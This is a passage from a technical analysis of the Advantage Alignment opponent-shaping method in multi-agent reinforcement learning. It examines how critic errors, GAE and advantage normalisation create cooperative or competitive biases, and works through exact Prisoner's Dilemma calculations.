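When $\beta\gamma b = 1$, the biased part of learning reduces to summed-reward training, but the zero-mean term remains. Duque and colleagues write in their appendix that learning "collapses to simply doing summed-reward training" in this case, which is true of the whole learning process only if the zero-mean term does not affect the expected gradient.

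### What different values of κ mean

At $\kappa = 0$, the agent is selfish apart from the zero-mean term. When $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1, the agent counts its own reward in full and its co-players' rewards in part. Such reward mixtures are common. For instance, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) uses a weighted sum of two players' rewards, in which a selfish agent has weights 1 and 0 and a prosocial agent has weights 1 and 1.

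*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) expresses the mixture as an exchange. Each of $n$ agents keeps a proportion $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The agent's own reward then has weight $s$ and each co-player's has weight $(1-s)/(n-1)$. Only the ratio of these weights affects the direction of learning, so the two descriptions agree when

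$$\kappa = \frac{1-s}{s\,(n-1)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s = \frac{1}{1+\kappa\,(n-1)}.$$

The same $\kappa$ makes an agent less self-interested in a larger group, because the agent gives weight $\kappa$ to each co-player. For example, $\kappa = 0.5$ corresponds to keeping two thirds of one's reward with two players, but only 22% with eight, where the agent gives weight 0.5 to each of seven co-players.

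The 2025 paper also defines the self-interest level of a dilemma as the largest $s$ at which every agent prefers to cooperate. For one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above, this level is 0.6, which corresponds to $\kappa = 2/3$, so a cooperative bias well short of full reward sharing can remove the dilemma.

When $\kappa$ is above 1, the agent values its co-players' rewards more than its own, so a stronger cooperative bias can reduce the group's total reward. At $\kappa = 2$, the agent would give up 1.9 units of reward to provide a co-player with 1. If two such agents do this for each other, each ends up 0.9 worse off.

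When $\kappa$ is below 0, the agent benefits from its co-players' losses. With two players and $\kappa = -1$, it learns from $A^1 - A^2$ and tries to maximise its lead over the co-player. If both players do this, they are in effect playing a zero-sum game and have no reason to look for joint gains. The method is thus not inherently cooperative, because an agent with a negative $b$ has a competitive bias.

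Unlike $\beta$, $\kappa$ is a pure number, so it can be compared across games. The investment experiments used $\beta = 0.2$. With a discount of 0.9 throughout the added term, $\kappa = 1$ requires $b$ to be about 5.6. Late in an episode, the discounts in $W$ add up to 9, so the agent's estimated advantages would have to average about 0.62 per step. Duque and colleagues do not report measured values of $b$, so it is unclear how close their agents came to full reward sharing.

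### How b changes over an episode and between agents

The paper writes $b^i$ as a single number, but the mean of $W$ depends on the time step. At the first step there are no past advantages, so $W$ is zero. If the agent's estimated advantages average $m$ at every step, then

$$b_t = m\sum_{l=1}^{t}\gamma^l = m\,\frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^t)}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0 at the first step, $0.9m$ at the second and about $5.9m$ at the eleventh, and it approaches $9m$. In the variant that divides by $1+t$ instead of discounting, the mean is $m\,t/(1+t)$, which also starts at 0 but reaches half its limit at the second step.

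Neither variant gives the agent a direct reason to help at the first step. In a one-round game, Advantage Alignment is identical to the selfish policy gradient. If an agent learns to cooperate in the first round of a longer game, either cooperating has a higher advantage for the agent itself, perhaps because the co-player will reciprocate, or its network has generalised from later rounds.

Using one number for all steps also makes the name "zero-mean" inaccurate. If $b$ is the average over a whole episode, $W - b$ equals $-b$ at the first step, so the "zero-mean" term exactly cancels the cooperative bias there. Using a separate mean $b_t$ for each step fixes this, but the weight $\kappa_t = \beta\gamma b_t$ then changes during the episode. The agent weights all of its co-players' future rewards by $\kappa_t$ at step $t$, then by $\kappa_{t+1}$ at the next step. In general, no fixed mixture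 of rewards produces this behaviour. The equivalence with reward sharing therefore holds for each step separately, but only approximately for the whole episode, once $b_t$ has levelled off.

Agents can also differ in $b$. An agent whose critic lags further behind, or whose rewards are in larger units, has a larger $b$ and puts more weight on its co-players. In a two-player game, one agent could have $\kappa$ near 1 and cooperate unconditionally, while the other has $\kappa$ near 0, learns selfishly and can exploit the first. Self-play makes this less likely because agents in the same role share one set of parameters, but the companies and investors in the 2026 experiments had separate parameters and could have had different values of $b$.

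Unequal sharing is not necessarily harmful. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gave agents different preferences about sharing rewards, and found that mixed groups learned policies that generalized better than uniform groups' policies did. In uniform groups, some agents often neglected their own task and worked only for the shared reward. The mixture in those experiments was chosen deliberately, whereas in Advantage Alignment it depends on errors in the critics.

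### What the zero-mean term does to learning

The term is called zero-mean because its multiplier, $W - b$, averages zero. The term can still change the expected gradient if $W - b$ tends to be positive in some situations and negative in others. Schulman and colleagues prove that the expected gradient stays the same when one subtracts from an advantage a quantity that depends only on the past. Their proof doesn't cover this term, because $W - b$ multiplies the co-players' advantages rather than being subtracted from them.

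Suppose that $W_t$ depends only on what happened before the agent's present action, and that the state $s_t$ includes everything the players remember and base their actions on. Once the state is known, the present actions are then independent of $W_t$. Let $w_t(s)$ be the mean of $W_t$ when the present state is $s$, and let

$$g(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\ne i} A^j(s,\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)\Big].$$

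The vector $g(s)$ is the gradient of the co-players' total value with respect to how the agent acts in state $s$. Piche and colleagues likewise interpret the product inside the expectation as an approximate direction for improving the co-player's objective. Averaging first over the past and present actions for a given state, and then over states, gives the zero-mean term's contribution to the expected gradient at step $t$:

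$$\gamma^t\beta\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\big[(w_t(s_t)-b_t)\,g(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^t\beta\gamma\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(w_t(s_t),\,g(s_t)\big).$$

The second expression follows because $w_t(s_t)$ has mean $b_t$. The covariance is taken separately for each policy parameter. It measures whether changing that parameter helps the co-players more in states where the agent has usually fared well.

If the state carries no information about how the agent has fared, $w_t(s)$ equals $b_t$ everywhere and the covariance is zero. This happens when players without memory repeat a matrix game, because there is only one state. The zero-mean term then adds noise to individual gradient estimates, but the noise averages out over a large batch, leaving the cooperative bias.

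If the state does carry information about the past, the term makes the agent's help conditional. This is easiest to see when the policy is a table with separate parameters for each state. The covariance and the cooperative bias then combine, and the expected update in state $s$ is the one that would follow from the advantage

$$A^i + \beta\gamma\,w_t(s)\sum_{j\ne i}A^j.$$

In every state, the agent puts a weight on its co-players' rewards that depends on how well the agent has usually done before reaching that state. The cooperative bias is the average of this weight across states, and the zero-mean term is each state's difference from that average.

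In the earlier table for the second round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four values of $W$ are equally likely and average zero, so the cooperative bias $b$ is zero and only the zero-mean term remains. An agent that remembers the first round still learns to treat a cooperator better than a defector, but the four added terms cancel for an agent without memory.

The balance between $b$ and the variation in $w_t(s)$ therefore affects how an agent responds to exploitation. If $b$ is small relative to that variation, the weight becomes negative in states that usually follow bad outcomes, and the added term favours retaliation there. If $b$ is large, the weight stays positive in every state, so the added term favours helping even a co-player that has just exploited the agent, though less strongly than it favours helping a cooperative one. The cooperative bias can help agents learn to cooperate,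 but the conditional part is what could protect them from the exploitation that summed-reward agents suffer.

How much the state reveals about the past depends on the agents' memory. Duque and colleagues' 2024 Prisoner's Dilemma experiments used a recurrent network that takes the full history of play as input, so the policy can distinguish good past outcomes from bad ones. The networks in the investment experiments had no such memory, so the past can affect those agents' decisions only through what is visible in the present state, such as how much capital a company has accumulated.

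### Where generalized advantage estimation breaks the covariance formula

Correct advantages satisfy the assumption that $W_t$ depends only on the past. So do single TD errors ($\lambda = 0$), because the last one in $W_t$ ends with the critic's estimate for the present state. GAE with $\lambda > 0$ does not. Its estimate for an earlier step also includes later TD errors, including those at and after the present step. If $\gamma_W$ is the discount on past advantages and $\gamma$ the discount on rewards, collecting these later errors gives

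$$W^i_t = W^{i,\text{past}}_t + \Big(\sum_{l=1}^{t}(\gamma_W\gamma\lambda)^l\Big)\hat A^i_t,$$

where $W^{i,\text{past}}_t$ contains only TD errors from before step $t$. The weight on past advantages thus includes a multiple of the agent's present advantage.

This multiple is not small. With the settings of the investment experiments ($\gamma_W = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$), the sum in brackets approaches 5.5. Multiplying by $\beta\gamma_W = 0.18$ gives 0.99, so after the first few dozen steps the transformed advantage contains almost exactly

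$$\hat A^i_t \sum_{j\ne i}\hat A^j_t.$$

With one co-player, this product is positive when both players do better than expected or when both do worse, so it reinforces mutual harm as well as mutual benefit. Whether it favours cooperation depends on the game. When two players without memory each cooperate half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the product averages −2.81 if the agent cooperates and −2.31 if it defects, which slightly favours defection. Neither reward sharing nor the covariance formula accounts for this effect.

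## When the cooperative bias appears and when it vanishes

Whether Advantage Alignment has a cooperative bias depends on $b$, the mean of the past-advantage weight. If the critic is exact, $b$ is zero. Correct advantages average zero in every state, no matter how the agents got there, so every term in the weight has mean zero:

$$b_t = \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[A^i_k \mid s_k]\,\big] = 0.$$

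The same goes for GAE, because an exact critic's TD errors average zero and GAE only adds them up. Any cooperative bias must therefore come from errors in the critic. The critic has to be exact for the agents' current policies, which keep changing during training.

### The argument from critic lag

Duque and colleagues base their 2026 explanation on this change. A critic learns from episodes that earlier policies produced. If the agent has improved since then, the critic's values are too low, so the agent does better than predicted and the TD errors average above zero. GAE sums the TD errors and $W$ sums the GAE estimates, both with positive weights, so $b$ is positive too. Once the policy stops improving, the critic catches up and $b$ returns to zero. In their view, this early bias keeps the agents from falling into mutual defection before they have learned anything better.

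The statement in an appendix that "advantages are systematically underestimated" is a slip. The agents underestimate values and therefore overestimate advantages. In the paper's equations, the estimated advantages have a positive mean, when the correct mean is zero.

Critics are known to lag, and *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also notes that the critic's target drifts as the policy changes. The direction of the error needs checking.

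### Rising and falling returns

As Schulman and colleagues show, discounted TD errors add up to the actual return minus the critic's first prediction. On average, then,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\delta_t\Big] = V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0).$$

The sum is positive if the critic's estimate at the start of the episode is too low and negative if it is too high. If the critic's estimates are exact for an older set of policies, the right-hand side is the return under the current policies minus the return under the old ones. So a lagging critic produces positive TD errors when returns have been rising and negative ones when they have been falling.

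Improving a policy is much the same as raising returns when there is only one agent, but not when there are several. Each agent's gradient step raises its own return if the other agents' policies stay fixed, but when all agents take such steps at once in a social dilemma, they can all end up with lower returns.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a case. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value falls from 22.5 to 10 as two players go from even play, cooperating half the time, to mutual defection. Suppose the critic still predicts 12 when the players have already reached mutual defection. Each TD error is then

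$$1 + 0.9\times 12 - 12 = -0.2.$$

With single TD errors as advantage estimates and a discount of 0.9 on past advantages, $b$ approaches $-1.8$ in a long episode. At $\beta = 0.3$, this gives the co-player's reward a weight $\kappa$ of about $-0.49$. The agent therefore has a competitive bias, which pushes it further towards defection.

The independent learners of Foerster and colleagues scored lower than they would have with even play, and the performance of the language models that Piche and colleagues trained on their own rewards also declined. An Advantage Alignment agent with $b = 0$ and no memory follows the same expected gradient as these ordinary learners.

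Could critic lag turn such a decline around? A rough calculation suggests not. At even play, cooperating has an average advantage of −0.75 for the agent and +1.75 for the co-player, so the agent learns to cooperate only if

$$-0.75 + 1.75\,\kappa > 0,$$

which requires $\kappa$ above 0.43. Let $\kappa$ start at zero. After each update, let it equal 0.2 times the previous value of the left-hand side, since cooperation and returns have moved in that direction. With the advantages held fixed, the left-hand side goes from −0.75 to −1.01, then −1.10, and settles near −1.15. A slower critic makes it more negative still. The lag amplifies whatever trend is under way, and here the trend is towards defection.

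The argument therefore needs something else to start the rise in returns. Reciprocity could start it, because agents with memory can learn from the zero-mean term to treat cooperators better than defectors. Once cooperation becomes more rewarding and returns go up, the lag adds a cooperative bias as well. Returns may also rise at first simply because the agents are learning to play. In the Commons Harvest tests of Duque and colleagues (2024), every trained method scored above random agents, including ordinary PPO, which has no cooperative term. In a game like that, agents can raise their returns by learning to find apples, which would make $b$ positive for a reason unrelated to cooperation.

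The bias may help agents reach cooperation, but because it fades, it can't keep them there without reciprocity. If two agents have learned to cooperate unconditionally, each can gain by defecting once $b$ has returned to zero. When they begin to defect, returns fall, the critic's estimates are too high, and $b$ turns negative.

There is a further complication within an episode. Let $e_t$ be the average amount by which the critic underestimates the value of the state at step $t$. Then

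$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] = e_t - \gamma\, e_{t+1}.$$

The paper's chain of implications is valid if the mean TD error is positive at every step, but a critic that is too low everywhere does not guarantee this. For example, if the critic is too low by 1 at one step and by 2 at the next, the expected TD error at the first step with $\gamma = 0.9$ is $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$.

### What the contraction argument proves

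For the claim that the lagging critic's TD errors are positive, Duque and colleagues refer to a formal argument by Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*. That paper is about how fast a critic learns the values of a single, fixed policy. Learning proceeds in phases, each with $n$ fresh episodes from every state, and the critic updates each estimate from the next $k$ rewards and its own old prediction for the state after them. If $\Delta_t$ is the largest absolute error over all states after phase $t$, then with probability at least $1-p$,

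$$\Delta_t \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/p)}{n}} + \gamma^k\,\Delta_{t-1}.$$

The first term comes from the randomness of the rewards. The second is what remains of the old error, which shrinks by a factor of $\gamma^k$ per phase. This shrinking is the contraction Duque and colleagues refer to.

The theorem supports the claim that a critic catches up when the policy stops changing. It doesn't support the claim about the sign, because $\Delta_t$ is an absolute value and the bound is the same if the critic's estimates are too high. The policy also never changes in the paper, so the critic has no policy changes to lag behind.

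The contraction does help to estimate how large a lag can get. Suppose that each policy update changes every state's value by $d$, that the critic then fits its new targets perfectly, and that a fraction $\rho$ of the old error survives each fit. When the agents next compute advantages, the critic is too low by

$$c = d + \rho d + \rho^2 d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-\rho}.$$

If $d$ is negative, so is $c$. For one-step targets, $\rho = \gamma$, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the critic lags by 100 updates' worth of change. PPO critics commonly learn from targets that mix returns of different lengths, as GAE does. The surviving fraction is then

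$$\rho = \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda},$$

the factor that Kearns and Singh derive for such targets. With $\lambda = 0.95$ it is 0.83, and the lag shrinks to about 6 updates. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes a further option, in which the critic has its own $\lambda$, typically 1, so that it learns from complete returns. Only the latest update's change would then be missing.

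Real critics don't fit their targets perfectly, so they lag more than this. The extra lag depends on settings that differ between the experiments. In the 2024 Prisoner's Dilemma, the critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's, which should reduce the lag, but the settings also include a slowly updated copy of the critic, which should increase it. In the investment experiments, the two learning rates were equal. Neither paper reports how far off the critic was, or in which direction.

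### Starting estimates and reward shifts

A critic is usually least accurate before training, when its error does not come from lag. Neural-network critics often start with predictions near zero. If all predictions are exactly zero, the TD error equals the reward, so $b$ has the same sign as the average reward.

The bias therefore depends on whether a constant is added to every reward, which should be irrelevant. In a game whose length the players can't affect, adding the constant changes neither their incentives nor their correct advantages. But it raises every true value, and so moves the starting critic from too high to too low. The table shows the effect at even play in long episodes, with single TD errors, a discount of 0.9 on past advantages and $\beta = 0.3$. Payoffs are listed in the order mutual cooperation, exploited, exploiting, mutual defection.

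| Agent's payoffs | Average reward | $b$ with a critic at zero | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 5, 1 (matrix used so far) | 2.25 | 20.3 | 5.5 |
| −1, −3, 0, −2 (Foerster and colleagues) | −1.5 | −13.5 | −3.6 |
| The same plus 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same plus 3 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 3.6 |

The last three rows are strategically the same game. Yet the agent initially weights its co-player's reward more than three times as heavily as its own in one version, and gives it a negative weight in another. Both effects shrink as the critic learns, but they are far larger in magnitude than the 0.43 that cooperation requires at even play, and they act when the policies are easiest to change. In games with positive rewards, I suspect this effect is a more reliable source of early cooperative bias than lag, since it doesn't require rising returns.

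*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) shows that a bad starting critic can by itself distort learning in language models that write long chains of reasoning. The critic started as a copy of a reward model, which tends to give unfinished answers low scores. The advantages of early words were therefore too high, and the models learned to write shorter answers. The remedy was to train the critic alone first, until its predictions were good. The same pretraining would be a useful test for Advantage Alignment, because if the agents still learned to cooperate, the critic's starting estimates could not be the reason.

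Some critics overestimate for another reason. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) studies algorithms in which the policy directly maximises the critic's estimate for each action. Such a policy favours actions that the critic overrates, so the estimates become too high. This result does not carry over directly to PPO, because PPO's critic only rates states and its policy does not maximise those ratings. It does show that the rule "the critic lags, so it is too low" does not hold for all of reinforcement learning.

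### How large the bias can get

Suppose the critic is too low by the same amount $c$ in every state. With the settings of the investment experiments ($\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.95$, a discount $\gamma_W = 0.9$ on past advantages and $\beta = 0.2$), each TD error is too high by $0.01c$. GAE adds these errors up to

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,c}{1-\gamma\lambda} = \frac{0.01\,c}{0.0595} \approx 0.17\,c,$$

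and the discounted sum over past steps multiplies this by up to 9:

$$b \approx 9 \times 0.17\,c \approx 1.5\,c, \qquad \kappa = \beta\gamma_W b \approx 0.27\,c.$$

The agent reaches full reward sharing, $\kappa = 1$, when $c$ is about 3.7, which is a small error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 per step is worth 100, so a critic that misses an improvement of 0.037 per step is already too low by 3.7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from even play to mutual cooperation would raise the value by 75. A critic that missed a fifth of this rise would be too low by 15 and give $\kappa \approx 4$, well past the point where generosity becomes wasteful. If the critic is instead too high by 3.7, $\kappa$ is −1.

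These figures are for the middle of a long episode. At the start, the weight takes 22 steps to reach 90% of its final level. At the end, if no value follows the last step, a critic that is still too low by $c$ adds $c$ to the last TD error instead of $0.01c$.

In ordinary policy-gradient learning, a smaller $\lambda$ means more bias from the critic, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* notes. With a uniform error, however, the bias $b$ in the past-advantage weight grows with $\lambda$, from $0.09c$ at $\lambda = 0$ to $1.5c$ at $\lambda = 0.95$ and $9c$ at $\lambda = 1$. The cooperative bias is largest at $\lambda = 1$, where the agent's own gradient is unbiased.

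### What the missing normaliser would have done

Dropping the normaliser of the co-player's softmax policy is harmless only while advantages average zero, which they don't when the critic is wrong.

Let the agent's estimated advantage be too high by $m(s)$, an amount that depends only on the state. With the normaliser in place, this error contributes the following to the shaping term in state $s$:

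$$\beta\, m(s) \sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\Big(\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s,a^2)-\sum_{a'}\pi^2(a'\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s,a')\Big) = 0.$$

The average minus itself is zero, so the error cancels. Without the normaliser, what remains is

$$\beta\, m(s) \sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s,a^2).$$

The cooperative bias is the direction in which the agent raises the co-player's return, averaged over everything the co-player might do.

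The normaliser reflects that an agent cannot make all of its co-player's actions more likely at once. If the agent helps regardless of what the co-player does, the co-player has no reason to choose one action over another. The full derivation therefore does not reward unconditional help, and the cooperative bias is a by-product of an approximation combined with a faulty critic. The theory of opponent shaping does not justify the bias, though it may still be useful.

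The cancellation is exact for an error that is uniform across states in a long episode, and for any state-dependent error at $\lambda = 1$. In other cases, the estimate also includes the critic's error at later states, and those states depend on the players' actions, so part of the error remains. Keeping the normaliser would also have been difficult in the investment simulation, because its actions are continuous and the normaliser becomes an integral that Duque and colleagues (2024) describe as intractable.

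LOQA keeps part of the normaliser, the factor $1-\tilde\pi^2$. This factor halves the contribution of a uniform error when a co-player cooperates half the time, and the total weight on the error falls to 0.095 when the co-player cooperates 95% of the time. LOQA should therefore have a similar but weaker bias. Aghajohari and colleagues trained it on the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2. With these payoffs, the estimates of a critic starting near zero would be too high, so the early bias would be competitive. Their agents still learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. If the critics did start near zero, this is some evidence that agents can learn reciprocity without an early cooperative bias.

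### Centring advantages within a batch

Many PPO programs subtract the batch average from each advantage and divide the result by the batch's standard deviation. The documentation for RLinf, a reinforcement-learning library, describes this as a way to stabilise training. The effect of this normalisation on $b$ depends on where in the calculation it happens.

Centring the agent's own advantages before summing them into $W$ removes a uniform offset, and $b$ with it, whether the offset came from lag, starting estimates or a reward shift. An uneven offset is only partly removed. Suppose the advantage estimates are too high by 1 in the first half of a long episode and correct in the second half. After centring, they are off by +0.5 and then by −0.5, so $b_t$ approaches +4.5 in the first half, a cooperative bias, and −4.5 in the second, a competitive one. Centring each time step separately, across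 the episodes in a batch, avoids this. Computing baselines from groups of games instead of a critic has much the same effect.

If the program instead centres the transformed advantage just before the policy update, $b$ does not change, because subtracting the same number from every action's advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Centring only the co-players' advantages does not change $b$ either.

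So two implementations of the same formula can differ in whether they have a cooperative bias. Duque and colleagues do not mention centring in the settings they list for the investment experiments. A direct experiment would subtract from $W$ its batch average at each step, change nothing else, and check whether the agents still cooperate. They do not report such a run in either of their two papers.

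### Present errors in the past-advantage weight

With GAE, $W$ includes a multiple of the agent's present advantage. $W$ is then no longer independent of that advantage, and the weight on the co-players' advantages depends partly on the action the agent is about to evaluate.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* gives a related condition for critics that use information hidden from the policy. Such information is harmless if, given the state, it is independent of the current action. A weight built from GAE estimates fails this condition.

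The leak accounts for much of the cooperative bias. Of the $1.5c$ calculated above, only about $0.6c$ comes from TD errors before the current step. If the agents used only those errors, the critic's estimates would have to be too low by about 9.5, rather than 3.7, to produce full reward sharing.

The leak remains even when the critic is exact, unlike the rest of the bias. It adds a product of present advantages, which can have a non-zero mean even when each estimate averages zero. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that gives both players 0 and a gamble that gives both +1 or both −1 with equal probability. The two actions have the same average payoff, but the product is always 0 for the safe action and always 1 for the gamble, so the agent learns to gamble. If the gamble instead gave one player +1 and the other −1, the product would always be −1 and the agent would learn to avoid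 the gamble. The leak thus favours actions that make the players gain or lose together, whether or not those actions are cooperative.

The variant that divides by $1+t$ has a weaker leak. With the same $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the multiple of the present advantage inside the weight peaks at about 0.7 around the sixth step and falls to 0.16 by the hundredth, compared with 5.5 under discounting. Cutting off each earlier estimate at the present step removes the leak entirely but takes some extra computation.

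## Exact calculations in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

The mean $b$ of the past-advantage weight can be positive, zero or negative, depending on the critic. In a small enough game, one can calculate exactly how each value changes what the agents learn.

### The first update in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two agents play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agent's payoffs are 3 for CC, 0 for CD, 5 for DC and 1 for DD, where the first letter is the agent's own move and the second is the co-player's. Each agent remembers only the previous round and has a separate probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes. All these probabilities start at one half, so neither agent's behaviour depends on the past yet. The advantages are therefore the same as in a single round where both agents cooperate with probability one half, which gives +0.75 for CC, −2.25 for CD, +2.75 for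 DC and −1.25 for DD.

The update makes cooperation more likely if cooperating has a higher average transformed advantage than defecting. Call the difference the push towards cooperation. With the averages from the background section, the agent's own advantage contributes $-0.75-0.75=-1.5$, and the co-player's contributes $1.75+1.75=3.5$, which the method multiplies by $\beta\gamma W$. After a round with outcome $s$, the weight $W$ averages $\gamma A(s) + b$, where the first part comes from the round just played and the second from the critic's errors. The push is therefore

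$$-1.5 + 3.5\,\beta\gamma\,\big(\gamma A(s) + b\big).$$

This assumes that the critic is off by the same amount in every state and that the agents use single TD errors, so that the present advantage does not leak into the weight. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values that Duque and colleagues list for this game, the push is:

| Previous round | $b=-1$ | $b=0$ | $b=2$ | $b=3.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
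| CC | −1.81 | −0.86 | +1.03 | +2.63 |
| CD | −4.36 | −3.41 | −1.52 | +0.08 |
| DC | −0.11 | +0.84 | +2.73 | +4.34 |
| DD | −3.51 | −2.56 | −0.67 | +0.93 |

As in the earlier second-round example, an agent with a correct critic ($b=0$) learns to cooperate only after it has exploited the co-player. At $b=2$, it learns to cooperate after the co-player cooperated and to defect after the co-player defected, as tit-for-tat does. At $b=3.7$, the weight $\kappa = \beta\gamma b$ on the co-player's reward is almost exactly 1, as in summed-reward training. The agent then learns to cooperate after every outcome, so a defector can exploit it. At $b=-1$, the agent learns to defect after every outcome.

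### Where tit-for-tat comes from

The push has a selfish part of −1.5, a part of $0.945\,b$ from the cooperative bias, and a zero-mean term. Only the zero-mean term depends on the outcome. It contributes +0.64 after CC, −1.91 after CD, +2.34 after DC and −1.06 after DD, so it is positive exactly when the co-player cooperated.

The zero-mean term thus provides the reciprocity in tit-for-tat, but at $\beta = 0.3$ it is too weak to overcome the selfish part after mutual cooperation. The bias can make up the difference, though a bias that is too large also makes the agent cooperate after mutual defection. The pushes form tit-for-tat when $b$ is between 0.91 and 2.71 ($\kappa$ between about 0.25 and 0.73).

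A larger alignment weight $\beta$ would have the same effect without any bias. At $b=0$, the push after CC becomes positive once $\beta$ exceeds 0.71, while the pushes after CD and DD are negative for every $\beta$. So an agent with a correct critic can start to learn tit-for-tat, and raising $\beta$ further does not make it cooperate with a defector.

The range depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used by Foerster and colleagues (−1, −3, 0 and −2), the push is $-1 + 2\beta\gamma(\gamma A(s)+b)$. The advantages are +0.5, −1.5, +1.5 and −0.5. At $\beta=0.3$ and $b=0$, the agent now learns to defect even after DC, and tit-for-tat requires a $b$ between 1.40 and 2.30.

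Duque and colleagues ran a variant that divides by $1+t$ instead of discounting, so the previous round counts for less as the episode goes on. With the original payoffs, a DC outcome in the first round adds 1.44 to the push in the second. In the sixteenth and last round, the previous round adds at most 0.18, and neither amount outweighs the −1.5. Their agents remember the whole history and can respond to the average over all rounds, but a long run of mutual cooperation would add only about 0.79. At this $\beta$, agents that start from even play would therefore need a positive bias to begin learning tit-for-tat.

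### From one update to a policy

The table shows the direction of one update, but a single update changes little. Suppose the agents adjust the log-odds of cooperating, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of cooperating and defecting, with a step size of 0.1. At $b=2$, one exact update over a long episode raises cooperation from 50% to 54% after DC and to 51% after CC. It lowers cooperation to 48% after CD and to 49% after DD.

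These small changes affect the next update because the advantages depend on both policies. Suppose the co-player now cooperates with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ after the agent cooperated and $\tfrac12 - x$ after it defected. For an agent that still plays evenly, the selfish part of the push becomes $-1.5 + 6.3x$. It turns positive when $x$ exceeds 0.24, so the co-player must cooperate more than 74% of the time after cooperation and less than 26% after defection. Past that threshold, cooperating is in the agent's own interest, and it would keep learning to cooperate even without the bias.

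There are no past advantages in the first round, so the push there is −1.5 at every $b$, toward defection. Two agents that open with defection and then copy each other will defect forever. The next table shows what would happen if every push, including the one in the opening round, stayed the same until the policies became deterministic. The payoffs are long-run averages per round.

| $b$ | Agent cooperates after | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a constant defector |
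|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.89 | no outcome | 1 | 1 |
| −0.89 to 0.91 | DC | 1 | 1 |
| 0.91 to 2.71 | CC, DC | 1 | 1 |
| 2.71 to 3.61 | CC, DC, DD | 3 | 0.5 |
| above 3.61 | every outcome | 3 | 0 |

Only agents with a bias slightly too large for tit-for-tat escape the initial mutual defection without becoming unconditional cooperators. They cooperate after DD, so both agents switch to cooperation in the second round and stay there. Cooperating after DD also makes them somewhat exploitable. A co-player that always defects, starting when such an agent is about to cooperate, earns alternating payoffs of 5 and 1, for a discounted return of 31.1, compared with 30 for cooperating. In actual training, random moves mix up the early rounds and the pushes change, so agents at $b=2$ could also reach cooperation.

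### Pushes near mutual tit-for-tat

The same kind of calculation shows whether agents would keep playing tit-for-tat once they had learned it. Let both play tit-for-tat, open with cooperation and make only rare mistakes. If one of them defects by mistake, the two then take turns defecting. For the player that defected first, this sequence is worth 26.3, for the other 23.7, and for both, uninterrupted cooperation is worth 30. The resulting pushes towards cooperation, with a correct critic and $\beta = 0.3$, are:

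| Previous round | Tit-for-tat's move | Selfish learner | Advantage Alignment, $b=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | cooperate | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| CD | defect | +3.7 | −6.0 |
| DC | cooperate | +13.7 | −0.9 |
| DD | defect | +13.7 | −65.6 |

A selfish learner facing tit-for-tat does best to forgive a mistake, because retaliating prolongs the cycle of defection. It therefore learns to stop retaliating, which removes the threat that made defection unprofitable. Under Advantage Alignment, the mistake makes the agent's past-advantage weight strongly negative, so the agent keeps retaliating.

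After DC, where the agent defected by mistake, the weight is also negative, because the coming retaliation lowers the advantage of that round. The agent then learns to defect again instead of returning to cooperation. A small positive bias corrects this. For any $b$ between 0.21 and 3.5, all four pushes are toward tit-for-tat. The push toward cooperation after CC remains until $b$ falls below −2.2. When mistakes are rare, the agents learn slowly about the states other than CC.

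Duque and colleagues report that their trained agents behave much like tit-for-tat. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this in any of six runs with their own reconstruction of the method.

### The theorem on Nash equilibria

Some shaping methods push agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* illustrates this for LOLA with two riders on a tandem who face opposite ways. They choose pedalling forces $x$ and $y$, and their losses are $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$. Every pair of forces with $x+y=1$ is an equilibrium. LOLA makes both riders pedal harder, because each rider updates as if the other will respond by pedalling less hard. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at $x+y = 1.33$, where their average loss is 0.44, compared with 0 at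 the equilibria.

Duque and colleagues state a theorem that Advantage Alignment avoids this problem. According to the theorem, if the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium, the added term contributes nothing to the gradient and the update leaves the policies unchanged. They repeat in their 2026 paper that the method preserves Nash equilibria in general-sum games.

The proof starts with a lemma. In equilibrium, all the actions that a player takes with positive probability must have the same action value, since the player could otherwise gain by taking the best one more often. The state's value is the average of these equal action values, so each of the actions has an advantage of zero. For co-player $j$ facing agent $i$, this means

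$$\mathbb{E}_{a^i\sim\pi^i}\big[A^j(s,a^i,a^j)\big] = 0$$

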